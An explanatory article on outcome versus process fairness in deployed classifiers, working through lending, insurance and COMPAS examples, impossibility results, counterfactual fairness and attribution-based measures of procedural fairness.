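# Outcome fairness and process fairness as requirements on deployed classifiers, and which debiasing methods each one permits

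## What do outcome fairness and process fairness ask of a classifier?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and what would make that treatment fair. It usually concerns classifiers, which are rules that take in facts about a person and return one of a few answers, such as lend or decline, interview or reject, or release before trial or detain. Banks, employers and courts mostly get these rules from machine learning, where a program finds patterns in records of past cases. The records come from societies where race and sex have long shaped people's income, schooling and dealings with the police, so the patterns tend to reflect group differences.

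Outcome fairness constrains how a classifier's decisions or errors are distributed across groups, while process fairness constrains the information and reasoning behind each decision. Researchers also call these distributive and procedural fairness. An employer applies an outcome requirement by checking that men and women get interviews at the same rate, and a process requirement by removing sex from application forms before anyone reads them.

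Engineers have many debiasing methods, which change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs so that a classifier meets a fairness criterion. Many of these methods use group membership, which a process requirement may rule out. To understand this conflict, we need the criteria, which are easiest to follow with numbers.

### A lending example

Most classifiers decide in two steps. First, a model computes a score that estimates how likely some outcome is, such as repayment of a loan. Then a threshold turns the score into a decision. The lender approves everyone above the threshold and declines the rest. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that this design is so common because, if the score is the true probability of repayment given what the lender knows, the best rule is generally a threshold on that score. The threshold is one half when a default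 costs the lender as much as declining someone who would have repaid, and higher when a default costs more.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, here the share who would repay.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 600 applicants in A and 400 in B would repay. The lender uses one model with one threshold for everyone. The model is blind, meaning it does not take the protected attribute as an input when it decides (a model that does is called aware). Its decisions are as follows.

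| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 280 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 90 |
| Declined, would have repaid | 120 | 120 |
| Declined, would have defaulted | 320 | 510 |
| Total approved | 560 | 370 |

The true positive rate, the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves, is 80% in A and 70% in B. The false positive rate, the share of applicants who would default that the lender approves, is 20% in A and 15% in B. The lender gets 1,590 of 2,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 79.5%. No real lender sees the whole table, because it can't observe whether the people it declines would have repaid.

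Here a "positive" is something the applicant wants. In criminal justice, the positive class usually consists of people who reoffend, so a false positive there harms the person, as a false negative does here.

### The outcome criteria

The simplest outcome requirement is demographic parity, equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

The lender fails it, with 56% against 37%.

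Exact equality is a lot to ask of any real process, so a common relaxation looks at the selection-rate ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher:

ratio = P(approved | B) / P(approved | A) = 370/560 ≈ 0.66

The usual benchmark for this ratio is four-fifths. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The lender's ratio of 0.66 is well below the benchmark. With A's approvals fixed at 560, the lender would have to approve 448 people in B to meet it, 78 more than it does.

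The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. The second exception matters because, if only five women apply for a job, one hire more or less changes their selection rate by twenty percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed cut-offs like this raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

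The benchmark's official standing is also in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, chiefly because they push employers towards race-based decisions. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims based on unequal effects, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But agencies have acted on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC's agenda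 projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Later sections still use the four-fifths benchmark because it is convenient.

Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay, which is a well-known weakness. The lender could satisfy it by approving 190 of B's 630 declined applicants at random, of whom about 36 would repay and about 154 would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make this criticism and add that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' base rates differ. In this example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 600 people in A and 400 in B, a ratio of 0.67, which is hardly better than the imperfect model's ratio. To reach parity at any common approval rate between 40% and 60%, it would have to make 200 decisions that it knew to be wrong.

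Their alternative is equalised odds, which demands equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Among people who would repay, and among people who would not, the chance of getting a loan should not depend on group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies this requirement only to people who would repay. The perfect predictor satisfies both versions. The example lender fails both, to B's disadvantage. A good borrower in B has a 30% chance of being refused, compared with 20% in A, and a bad borrower in B is less likely to get a loan than one in A.

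Equalised odds depends heavily on the outcome it conditions on. If past injustice produced the difference in base rates, a model that predicts repayment accurately will pass the test and leave the injustice in place. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) gives the example of a bank that lends only to the wealthy. Because wealth makes repayment easier, the bank's decisions could be highly accurate, yet people from poorer families would never get a loan with which to improve their position. A defender of demographic parity can fairly reply to Hardt and colleagues that demographic parity is meant for cases like this. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends on whether one accepts the measured outcome as a fair measure of what people are owed, which statistics cannot settle.

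Calibration is a requirement on the score rather than on the decision. A score is calibrated if a predicted risk of x per cent corresponds to an observed rate of x per cent, in each group. With s for the predicted chance of repayment:

P(would repay | score = s, A) = P(would repay | score = s, B) = s

Calibration requires that, among applicants with a score of 70%, 70% repay whichever group they come from. Otherwise, a loan officer would have reason to read the same score differently for A and for B. Ordinary training often produces calibration without a fairness constraint. *Classification* fits a standard model, with no such constraint, to census data on income from three large American states and finds it close to calibrated for the largest racial groups and for both sexes. The paper adds that the model must be able to detect group membership, whether from the attribute itself or from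 other inputs.

A near relative of calibration looks only at people above the cut-off. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of approved people who repay. The criterion of equal PPV, often called predictive parity, is

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

The lender fails this one as well, with PPVs of 480/560 = 85.7% in A and 280/370 = 75.7% in B. The table does not show whether the lender's score is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated score can still produce different PPVs if most of A's approved applicants score far above the cut-off and most of B's score just above it.

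The same table supports two opposite complaints, and the figures behind both are correct. An advocate for B can say that the model rejects too many of B's good borrowers. The lender can answer that 24% of its loans to B already default, compared with 14% in A, so if anything it has been generous to B.

### The process requirement

All of these criteria depend on a few frequencies, so anyone who knows each person's group, decision (or score) and eventual outcome can check them without examining the model. This is useful because outsiders often have no access to it. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they ignore what the inputs mean and how the model combines them. A gap of 19 points in approval rates therefore looks the same whether the lender marked B's applicants down for being in B or relied on income figures that differ between the groups.

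Process fairness is concerned with exactly that difference. In its simplest form, it requires that a protected attribute must not affect how a person is judged. The most literal way to write this down is blindness. Let F be the model, X the ordinary inputs and G the protected attribute. Then

F(X, G) = F(X)

so that changing the entry for group, with everything else held fixed, never changes the result. The lender in the example passes, because its model has no such entry. It is the only requirement so far that the lender clearly meets. Blindness is a thin reading of the idea, however. Schwöbel and Remmers point out that other inputs can act as proxies, inputs which are not themselves protected but carry information about the protected attribute, as an address may do for race.

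Process fairness roughly corresponds to the ban in US law on disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe and Britain), which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Outcome fairness roughly corresponds to the rules on disparate impact (indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain), which cover neutral practices that have an unjustified unequal effect.

### Why no lender can meet every outcome criterion

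A better model would help with some of the failures in the example. But when base rates differ, several of the criteria are arithmetically incompatible for any classifier that makes mistakes.

Take one group of N people with base rate p. The approved people who default number FPR × (1−p) × N, and the approved people who repay number TPR × p × N, where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. Divide the first number by the second. By the definition of PPV, the result must equal (1−PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

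FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) uses this identity to show the conflict. The lender's figures satisfy it, with 1.5 × (80/480) × 0.8 = 0.20 in A and 0.667 × (90/280) × 0.7 = 0.15 in B.

Suppose the two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR. Then the only term on the right that differs is p/(1−p), which is 1.5 in A and 0.667 in B, so the false positive rate in A must be 2.25 times the rate in B. The only exception is when both rates are zero, either because the model never approves a defaulter or because it approves nobody who would repay.

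The same thing happens if one tries to repair the example by hand. If the lender finds better data on B and brings that group's true and false positive rates to 80% and 20%, the same as A's, equalised odds holds. The lender then approves 320 good borrowers and 120 bad ones in B, so PPV there is 72.7%, still well below A's 85.7%. The selection-rate ratio is 440/560, or 0.79, just below the four-fifths benchmark. If the lender instead requires a PPV of 85.7% in both groups and keeps the true positive rate at 80%, the false positive rate in B has to drop to 8.9%, which violates equalised odds.

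Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the approval rate is 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR in A and 0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × FPR in B. The difference is 0.2 × (TPR − FPR), which is zero only when the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so that its decisions give no information about repayment. *Classification* reports an example using American credit scores from 2003, where thresholds chosen to equalise acceptance rates gave the Black group a false positive rate more than three times that of the Asian group.

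The best-known instance of the conflict is an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in either group. Chouldechova's analysis of the 6,150 black and white defendants in the data showed that both sides were correct. The tool had roughly equal PPV at cut-offs of 4 or more on the ten-point scale. But 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. With equal PPV, those base rates necessarily make the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate about 1.6 times as high among black defendants.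 A large imbalance remained even at a cut-off of 7, higher than the one critics had called too low in ProPublica's analysis.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores before a threshold is applied. They require calibration in each group and balance, which means that people who would repay have the same average score in A as in B, and so do people who would default. A score can meet all these requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

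To see why, let x be the average score, shared by both groups, of people who would repay, and let y be the shared average for people who would default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·x + (1−p)·y, or p(1−x) = (1−p)y. This gives y = 1.5(1−x) for A and y = 0.667(1−x) for B. Both can be true only if x = 1 and y = 0, so every borrower who would repay must score 100% and every borrower who would default must score zero.

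Relaxing the conditions slightly helps little. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the conditions hold approximately, prediction must be approximately perfect or the base rates approximately equal. Replacing the model with a panel of human judges does not help either, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns conditions on the score, and Chouldechova's result concerns conditions on the decision. Neither prevents a lender from keeping a calibrated score and making decisions from it that satisfy equalised odds. PPV will still differ between the groups, but the lender may accept that. The lender would choose a separate cut-off for each group, since the cut-offs that give A and B the same error rates generally differ (and sometimes some randomness must be added). A cut-off that differs by protected group is a group-specific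 threshold. The lender could also use one to achieve demographic parity, by lowering the cut-off for B until 560 people clear it.

Blindness forbids using two thresholds, because two applicants with the same score can then get different answers solely because of their group. A lender that adopts them meets an outcome requirement by a method that the process requirement rules out. If the lender keeps its single threshold and blind model, it respects the process requirement but gives loans to 56% of A and 37% of B.

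## What can it mean for a decision process to be fair?

The lender in the worked example satisfies blindness, but few people who ask for a fair process would consider that enough. Machine-learning researchers have responded with stricter limits on what a model may use. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long used the term "fair process" more broadly, to include hearings, reasons and appeals.

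### Leaving out the attribute and its proxies

Blindness is often called "fairness through unawareness" in the research literature. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that proxies can defeat it.

For example, suppose a bank's loan officers approved 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, although both groups were equally likely to repay. The bank deletes group from the records and trains a model to imitate the officers using only the applicant's district. The groups are the same size, but 80% of A live in the north and 80% of B live in the south. If the officers ignored district, the records show an approval rate of 56% in the north (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and 44% in the south. A model that predicts the more common decision in each district approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which means it approves 80% of A and 20% of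 B. The gap has grown from 20 points to 60, even though the model never received anyone's group. Deleting group still helped, since a model that used it would have approved all of A and none of B.

Removing the proxies too can leave a classifier with no inputs. A strict rule against proxies would allow only inputs that carry no information about group, alone or in combination, and the bank in the example has no such inputs. Kusner and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to predict law students' grades. Besides race and sex, their only inputs were entrance exam scores and earlier grades, and they believed race and sex had affected both. A rule against inputs shaped by race or sex therefore left them with nothing to use.

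A strict ban on proxies would also remove inputs that most people would want to keep. Schwöbel and Remmers give the example of a job that requires an engineering degree. In many countries more men than women hold one, so the degree is a proxy for sex, but an employer hiring engineers has a good reason to ask about it. A workable rule needs more than correlation with group membership to separate acceptable proxies from unacceptable ones. Researchers have tried to make this distinction by asking the public and by tracing causes.

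### Using only inputs that people accept as fair

In the founding study, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues observed that people often have a moral sense of whether a fact should be used in a decision, and that criteria based on outcomes fail to capture this sense. They therefore defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair to use.

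People may change their minds about an input when they learn what it does, so the study has three versions of the measure. Let U be the set of all people in society, and let U_f be those who consider input f fair to use before they know anything about its effects. For a model with input set S,

feature-apriori fairness = |⋂ U_f| / |U|

where the intersection ⋂ runs over every f in S, so that a person counts only if they accept all of the inputs.

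For the second version, let Acc_f be the people who consider f fair to use if it makes the predictions more accurate. Then

feature-accuracy fairness = |⋂ C_f| / |U|

where C_f is U_f ∪ Acc_f (people in either set) if including f does raise the model's accuracy, and U_f if it does not.

For the third, let Disp_f be the people who consider f fair to use even if it increases the disparity between groups. Then

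feature-disparity fairness = |⋂ D_f| / |U|

where D_f is Disp_f if including f does increase the disparity, and U_f ∪ Disp_f if it does not.

To estimate these quantities, the researchers surveyed 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged nine inputs from ProPublica's data on COMPAS defendants in Broward County. For each input, they first said whether it was fair to use it to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. They then said whether using it was fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and finally whether using it was fair if it made black people more likely than white people to be assessed as high-risk. The percentages answering "fair" were as follows.

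| Input | No further information | If more accurate | If it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Degree of charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
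| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Support for using race doubled under the assumption that it improved accuracy, but it remained a minority view. Using gender and using age both gained majority support.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine inputs, including the empty one. With no inputs, a classifier gives everyone the same answer and is right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate classifier reached 68.1%, using race, gender, age, prior offences and two of the juvenile counts. It scored 0.12 on feature-apriori fairness, meaning that only 12 of the 100 workers accepted all six inputs. It scored 0.34 on the accuracy version and 0.10 on the disparity version. Apart from the classifier with no inputs, the fairest on all three measures used only the number of prior offences. It scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.84, and its accuracy was 63.0%, about 60% of the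 most accurate classifier's improvement over having no inputs.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also compared process fairness with outcome fairness, which they measured by adding the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants to the gap in false negative rates. The prior-offences classifier did very well on this measure. The most accurate classifier also did well, with a total gap of 0.23, even though most workers objected to its inputs. They concluded that requiring process fairness reduces accuracy somewhat but has little effect on outcome fairness. This is one result from one dataset, so it does not establish a general rule.

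A model can never score higher on this measure than its least popular input, so any model that uses race scores at most 0.21 on the first version, whatever its other inputs are. The number of possible models also doubles with each added input, so a lender with hundreds of inputs cannot test them all. The scores depend on who answers, and of the 100 workers, 84 were white and only three were black. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) objects that a measure built on people's judgements can reproduce their prejudices.

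Popular inputs can also be proxies for race. The number of prior offences, which 95% of the workers accepted, depends partly on whom the police arrest. If officers arrest black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same ones, the same record means different things for the two groups. The classifier with the highest process fairness in the study uses only this input.

Later surveys found less agreement than the measure requires. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire, and majorities judged half of them unfair to use. Respondents often disagreed, mostly about facts, such as whether a person's circumstances cause reoffending. A simple model correctly predicted a respondent's verdict on an input more than 85% of the time, using that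 respondent's ratings of the input on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether the person being assessed chose it. The two properties most closely tied to discrimination added no significant predictive power.

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the 2018 survey on bail decisions and extended it to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid, with 2,157 workers in all. On a consensus scale from 0 to 1, only 10 of the 56 inputs scored above 0.5, and five of those were in lending. In most domains, whether respondents thought an input would increase accuracy predicted their fairness judgement better than the other seven properties combined. Many people therefore seem to judge the fairness of a process partly by whether they think it works.

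Some also seem to be judgements about who benefits. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2020) asked a representative sample of 1,009 Americans to choose between tools for assessing defendants before trial that were blind to race or gender and tools that took it into account. Among those who were asked about race and got no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool. This group was small, because only 126 people got no further information and half of them were asked about gender instead. Others read a short passage arguing that a race-blind tool overestimates the risk posed by black defendants, because of the arrest patterns described above. In that group the average preference for blindness was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Computer scientists and practising lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

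However, people may not accept every use of race that helps a disadvantaged group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total. Participants across the political spectrum liked an algorithm that treated equally qualified people the same regardless of group, but they split over one that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, and conservatives rated it as badly as one that favoured the privileged. Telling participants that the system was historically unjust made no difference. These results may differ from those of Nyarko and colleagues because the passage in Nyarko's study presented race as a correction to a faulty measurement, whereas Lima and colleagues described a preference between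 people with similar records.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This test does not depend on public opinion. It changes the person's group and everything that group membership would have influenced, whereas blindness holds every other input fixed.

To apply it, one needs a causal model, which consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables and equations stating how each observed variable depends on its causes. Write F for the prediction, X for the ordinary inputs and G for the group. The requirement is

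P(F_{G←g} = y | X = x, G = g) = P(F_{G←g′} = y | X = x, G = g)

for every possible prediction y and every other group g′. Here F_{G←g′} stands for the prediction the person would have received if their group had been g′ and the consequences had followed through the equations.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. The insurer can see the car but not the aggression. To put numbers on it, let G be 1 for half of drivers and 0 for the rest, and let U be aggression, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Suppose

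preference for red: X = 2G + U

expected claims relative to average, in dollars: Y = 100U

An insurer that fits a straight line to X alone gets the blind model 50X − 50. An insurer that also uses group gets the aware model 100X − 200G, which equals 100U.

To test a driver with G = 1 and X = 3, we first infer that the background variable U is 1, then set G to 0, and then calculate that X would have been 1. The blind model fails because it charges this driver $100 above average but would have charged the average price if the driver had been in the other group. The aware model passes because it gives $100 in both cases. The blindness test reverses these verdicts, because changing G while holding X at 3 doesn't affect the blind model's answer but moves the aware model's from $100 to $300. In this example, the first test, which is the stricter of the two process requirements, requires the insurer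 to use the protected attribute.

The simplest way to pass the test is to predict only from things that group membership does not influence. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption for finding them:

1. The modeller uses only observed inputs that group does not affect. This requires knowing what influences what, but few inputs usually survive.
2. The modeller posits a hidden trait, such as a student's knowledge, and infers its likely value from the observed data.
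3. The modeller assumes that each observed input is the sum of a part caused by the protected attributes and a remainder, and predicts from the remainders.

They tested the second and third levels on records of 21,790 students from 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. The counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.929 with the hidden trait and 0.918 with remainders, about 6% and 5% larger than the full model's. The remainder method still uses race and sex, because it in effect scores each student relative to the model's prediction for their race and sex.

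These results are only as reliable as the causal model. Kusner and colleagues checked whether the ordinary models were counterfactually fair by assuming that their own hidden-trait model was true. They acknowledge that even experiments generally cannot fully test such a model's equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Two experts could accept the same records but disagree about why a group has lower exam scores, and so reach opposite verdicts on whether a decision is fair. It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race. An experimenter can change the name on a job application, but that changes only how an employer perceives the applicant's race, not the applicant's upbringing. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the definition has no clear meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to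 compare.

Although counterfactual fairness is defined in terms of causes, it is close to an outcome requirement. In the insurance example, aggression is distributed identically in both groups, so predictions based on aggression alone are too. Kusner and colleagues prove that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity under certain conditions, chiefly that the observed data determine the background variables the model uses. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, goes further, claiming that counterfactual fairness always implies demographic parity and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. If being in B makes people less able to repay, perhaps because employers discriminate against them,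 then even a perfect forecast of repayment violates both criteria.

A lender or university may think that this goes too far, since some effects of group membership seem acceptable. Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets the modeller choose which effects to allow. Kusner and colleagues use the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate partly because they tended to apply for more competitive courses. If the modeller regards the choice of course as the applicant's own, the path from sex through course to rejection is acceptable, and the model may use the course without adjustment. A direct path from sex to rejection remains forbidden. This version permits unequal acceptance rates, so it no longer resembles demographic parity. It also requires more causal knowledge. Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness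 Field Guide* that work on separate causal paths often assumes that the complete causal graph is known. Even then, the modeller cannot tell from the graph whether a woman's choice of course was free or a response to discouragement.

### The older and wider meaning

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls classified procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right result. In perfect procedural justice, the standard exists and the procedure is sure to meet it, as when the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice. In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure reliably meets it. A criminal trial, for example, should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and any result is just if people followed the procedure, as in a series of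 fair bets.

Schwöbel and Remmers classify blindness and counterfactual fairness as pure procedural justice. That classification describes the motive behind those rules well, but it fits lending badly. An applicant either would or would not repay, and no model predicts this perfectly, so a loan decision looks more like a trial than a bet. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) also sets pure procedural justice aside, and argues that justice and group fairness are compatible only when justice is perfectly realised. If lending is an imperfect procedure, a borrower who would have repaid but was refused has a complaint even if every input was acceptable, and needs some way to make it.

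Psychologists have found that people care a good deal about whether a decision process is fair. In experiments published in 1975, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of running a legal dispute. Participants tended to think a hearing fairer when the parties controlled the presentation of their own evidence, even if they went on to lose. Later researchers called this "voice". In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for fair procedures. They should apply consistently across people and over time, suppress bias, rely on accurate information, allow correction, represent the concerns of those affected and meet ethical standards. *Legally Binding but Unfair?* (2024) uses these criteria to assess privacy policies. A classifier that applies one fixed rule to everyone does well on consistency, probably better than a team of loan officers. Whether it allows correction depends on the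 organisation that runs it.

In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) criticise machine-learning researchers for treating procedural fairness as a question about input features, which they call "a narrow and misguided view of what this legal term means". They argue that procedural justice in law concerns the institutions around a decision, including whether people can contest it and whether the organisation took due care. Suppose two banks use the same model with the same inputs. One tells applicants why it refused them and lets them correct a wrong income figure, while the other sends a one-line rejection. Every measure in the previous three parts gives the banks identical scores, but few people would call their procedures equally fair.

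Recent work describes what the narrow measures miss. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: that an input value was wrong, that the model neglected information that should have overruled its answer, or that comparably good models disagree about the person (predictive multiplicity). A rule about which inputs a model may use would not detect any of these problems. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people's acceptance of decisions depends on voice, neutrality, respect and intelligible explanations. It calls for plain notice of the right to challenge a decision, an impartial review within a set time, and a remedy.

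The best defense of input rules is that auditors can test them. An auditor with access to a model can change an entry and see whether the output changes, or use feature attribution to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Nobody can test a loan officer's reasoning this way. Xiang and Raji concede part of this, writing that discrimination is, in theory, easier to measure in algorithms than in people. Appeals help only those who use them, and an applicant who sees one refusal cannot know that the model relies on a proxy. A reviewer also needs a standard for deciding whether a complaint is justified. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) combines the two approaches by taking counterfactual fairness as the standard and proposing evidentiary rights that individuals could use to enforce it.

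Xiang and Raji are right about the meaning of the term, and a lender that only checks its inputs has not shown that its process is fair. The choice of debiasing method, however, depends mostly on the narrow meaning, because a rule about inputs can forbid a method outright, while a bank can offer notice and appeal with any method. The wider meaning still has some effect on the choice, since a bank that uses group-specific thresholds and gives honest reasons would have to tell some applicants that the same score would have been enough if they had belonged to the other group.

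## Can two people get the same decision for different reasons?

A rule about which inputs a model may use does not control how the model combines them. A lender could approve two applicants with identical figures, one mainly for her income and the other mainly for his time in the job. If the difference follows group membership, the lender is holding groups A and B to different standards, even if it approves both at the same rate. Several recent papers propose detecting this by estimating how much each input contributed to each decision and comparing the estimates across groups.

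### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one particular prediction. Suppose a lender's model uses income (I, in tens of thousands of dollars above the average) and time in the current job (J, in years above the average):

score = 50 + 4I + 2J + I×J

The average applicant scores 50, and the lender approves anyone above 60. An applicant with I = 2 and J = 3 scores 70. Attribution divides the 20 points above the average between the two inputs.

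SHAP, a popular method that comes from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected score changes. Let v(S) be the average score of applicants who share this applicant's values on the inputs in S. With two inputs, the attribution for income is

φ_I = ½[v(I) − v(∅)] + ½[v(I, J) − v(J)]

This example assumes that income and time in the job are unrelated across applicants. Adding income to the calculation first raises the expected score from 50 to 58, and time in the job then adds the other 12 points. Adding time in the job first raises the score by 6 points, and income then adds 14. Averaging the two orders gives 11 points to income and 9 to time in the job. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order.

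Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline b, here the average applicant, to the actual applicant x, and adds up each input's effect on the score f along the way:

IG_j(x; b) = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j [b + α(x − b)] dα

The slope of the score with respect to income is 4 + J. Since J rises from 0 to 3 along the line, the slope averages 5.5, and two units of income contribute 11 points. The slope for time in the job averages 3, so three years contribute 9 points. The methods agree here, but they can differ on more complicated models. SHAP needs only a model's outputs, while integrated gradients needs its slopes, which usually requires access to the model.

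Now suppose the lender uses a different formula for group B:

score = 50 + I + 4J + I×J

An applicant in group B with the same income and time in the job also scores 70, but the attributions are 5 points for income and 15 for time in the job. Both applicants get the loan, so the decisions don't violate an outcome criterion. This lender violates blindness because it has to know the applicant's group to choose a formula. Blindness would still permit a lender to use one formula in the north and another in the south.

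Correlated inputs make attributions harder to interpret. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that SHAP can share credit between a protected attribute and its proxies even when the model excludes the attribute. The bank's model, for example, approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, and 80% of A and 20% of B live in the north. For a northerner in A, the formula above gives district an attribution of 0.35 and group an attribution of ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15, although the model never receives anyone's group. Versions of SHAP that ignore correlations when they average would give group an attribution of zero. A positive attribution for race therefore doesn't show by itself that the model uses race.

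### Comparing similar people across groups

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group version of process fairness, in which similar people from different groups should have similar decision processes. Its measure, GPF_FAE, uses attributions to represent the process.

1. Pick 50 people at random from group A, and find the person in B whose inputs are closest to each one's.
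2. Do the same starting from B, which makes 100 pairs.
3. Compute SHAP attributions for everyone in the pairs.
4. Measure the distance between A's set of attributions and B's, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
5. Shuffle the group labels many times and report how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

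The result is a p-value. Wang and colleagues call a model unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less and very fair if it is near 1. Two unrelated samples from the same distribution would give a p-value of about 0.5 on average. Values near 1 are possible because matched people can have almost identical attributions, which makes the real sets closer to each other than nearly any shuffled sets are.

To test the measure, the researchers built a fair and an unfair model on each of nine datasets. They trained the fair models only on inputs weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and checked that the unfair ones clearly favoured the advantaged group. The unfair models all scored 0.012 or less, and eight of the fair ones scored at least 0.94. The fair model for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, scored only 0.525. Its test set of 200 people was too small to supply 100 close pairs,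 and searching all 1,000 applicants raised the score to 0.708. The measure also failed to detect some unfair models when it used only a few pairs. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of evidence for it, so it is a poor way to measure how unfair a model is.

On COMPAS, an ordinary neural network that took race as an input passed with a score of 0.619. Wang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the definition of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, under which any model that uses race scores poorly. A model can receive race as an input and make little use of it. But the same network labelled one racial group high-risk more often than the other, by 24 percentage points.

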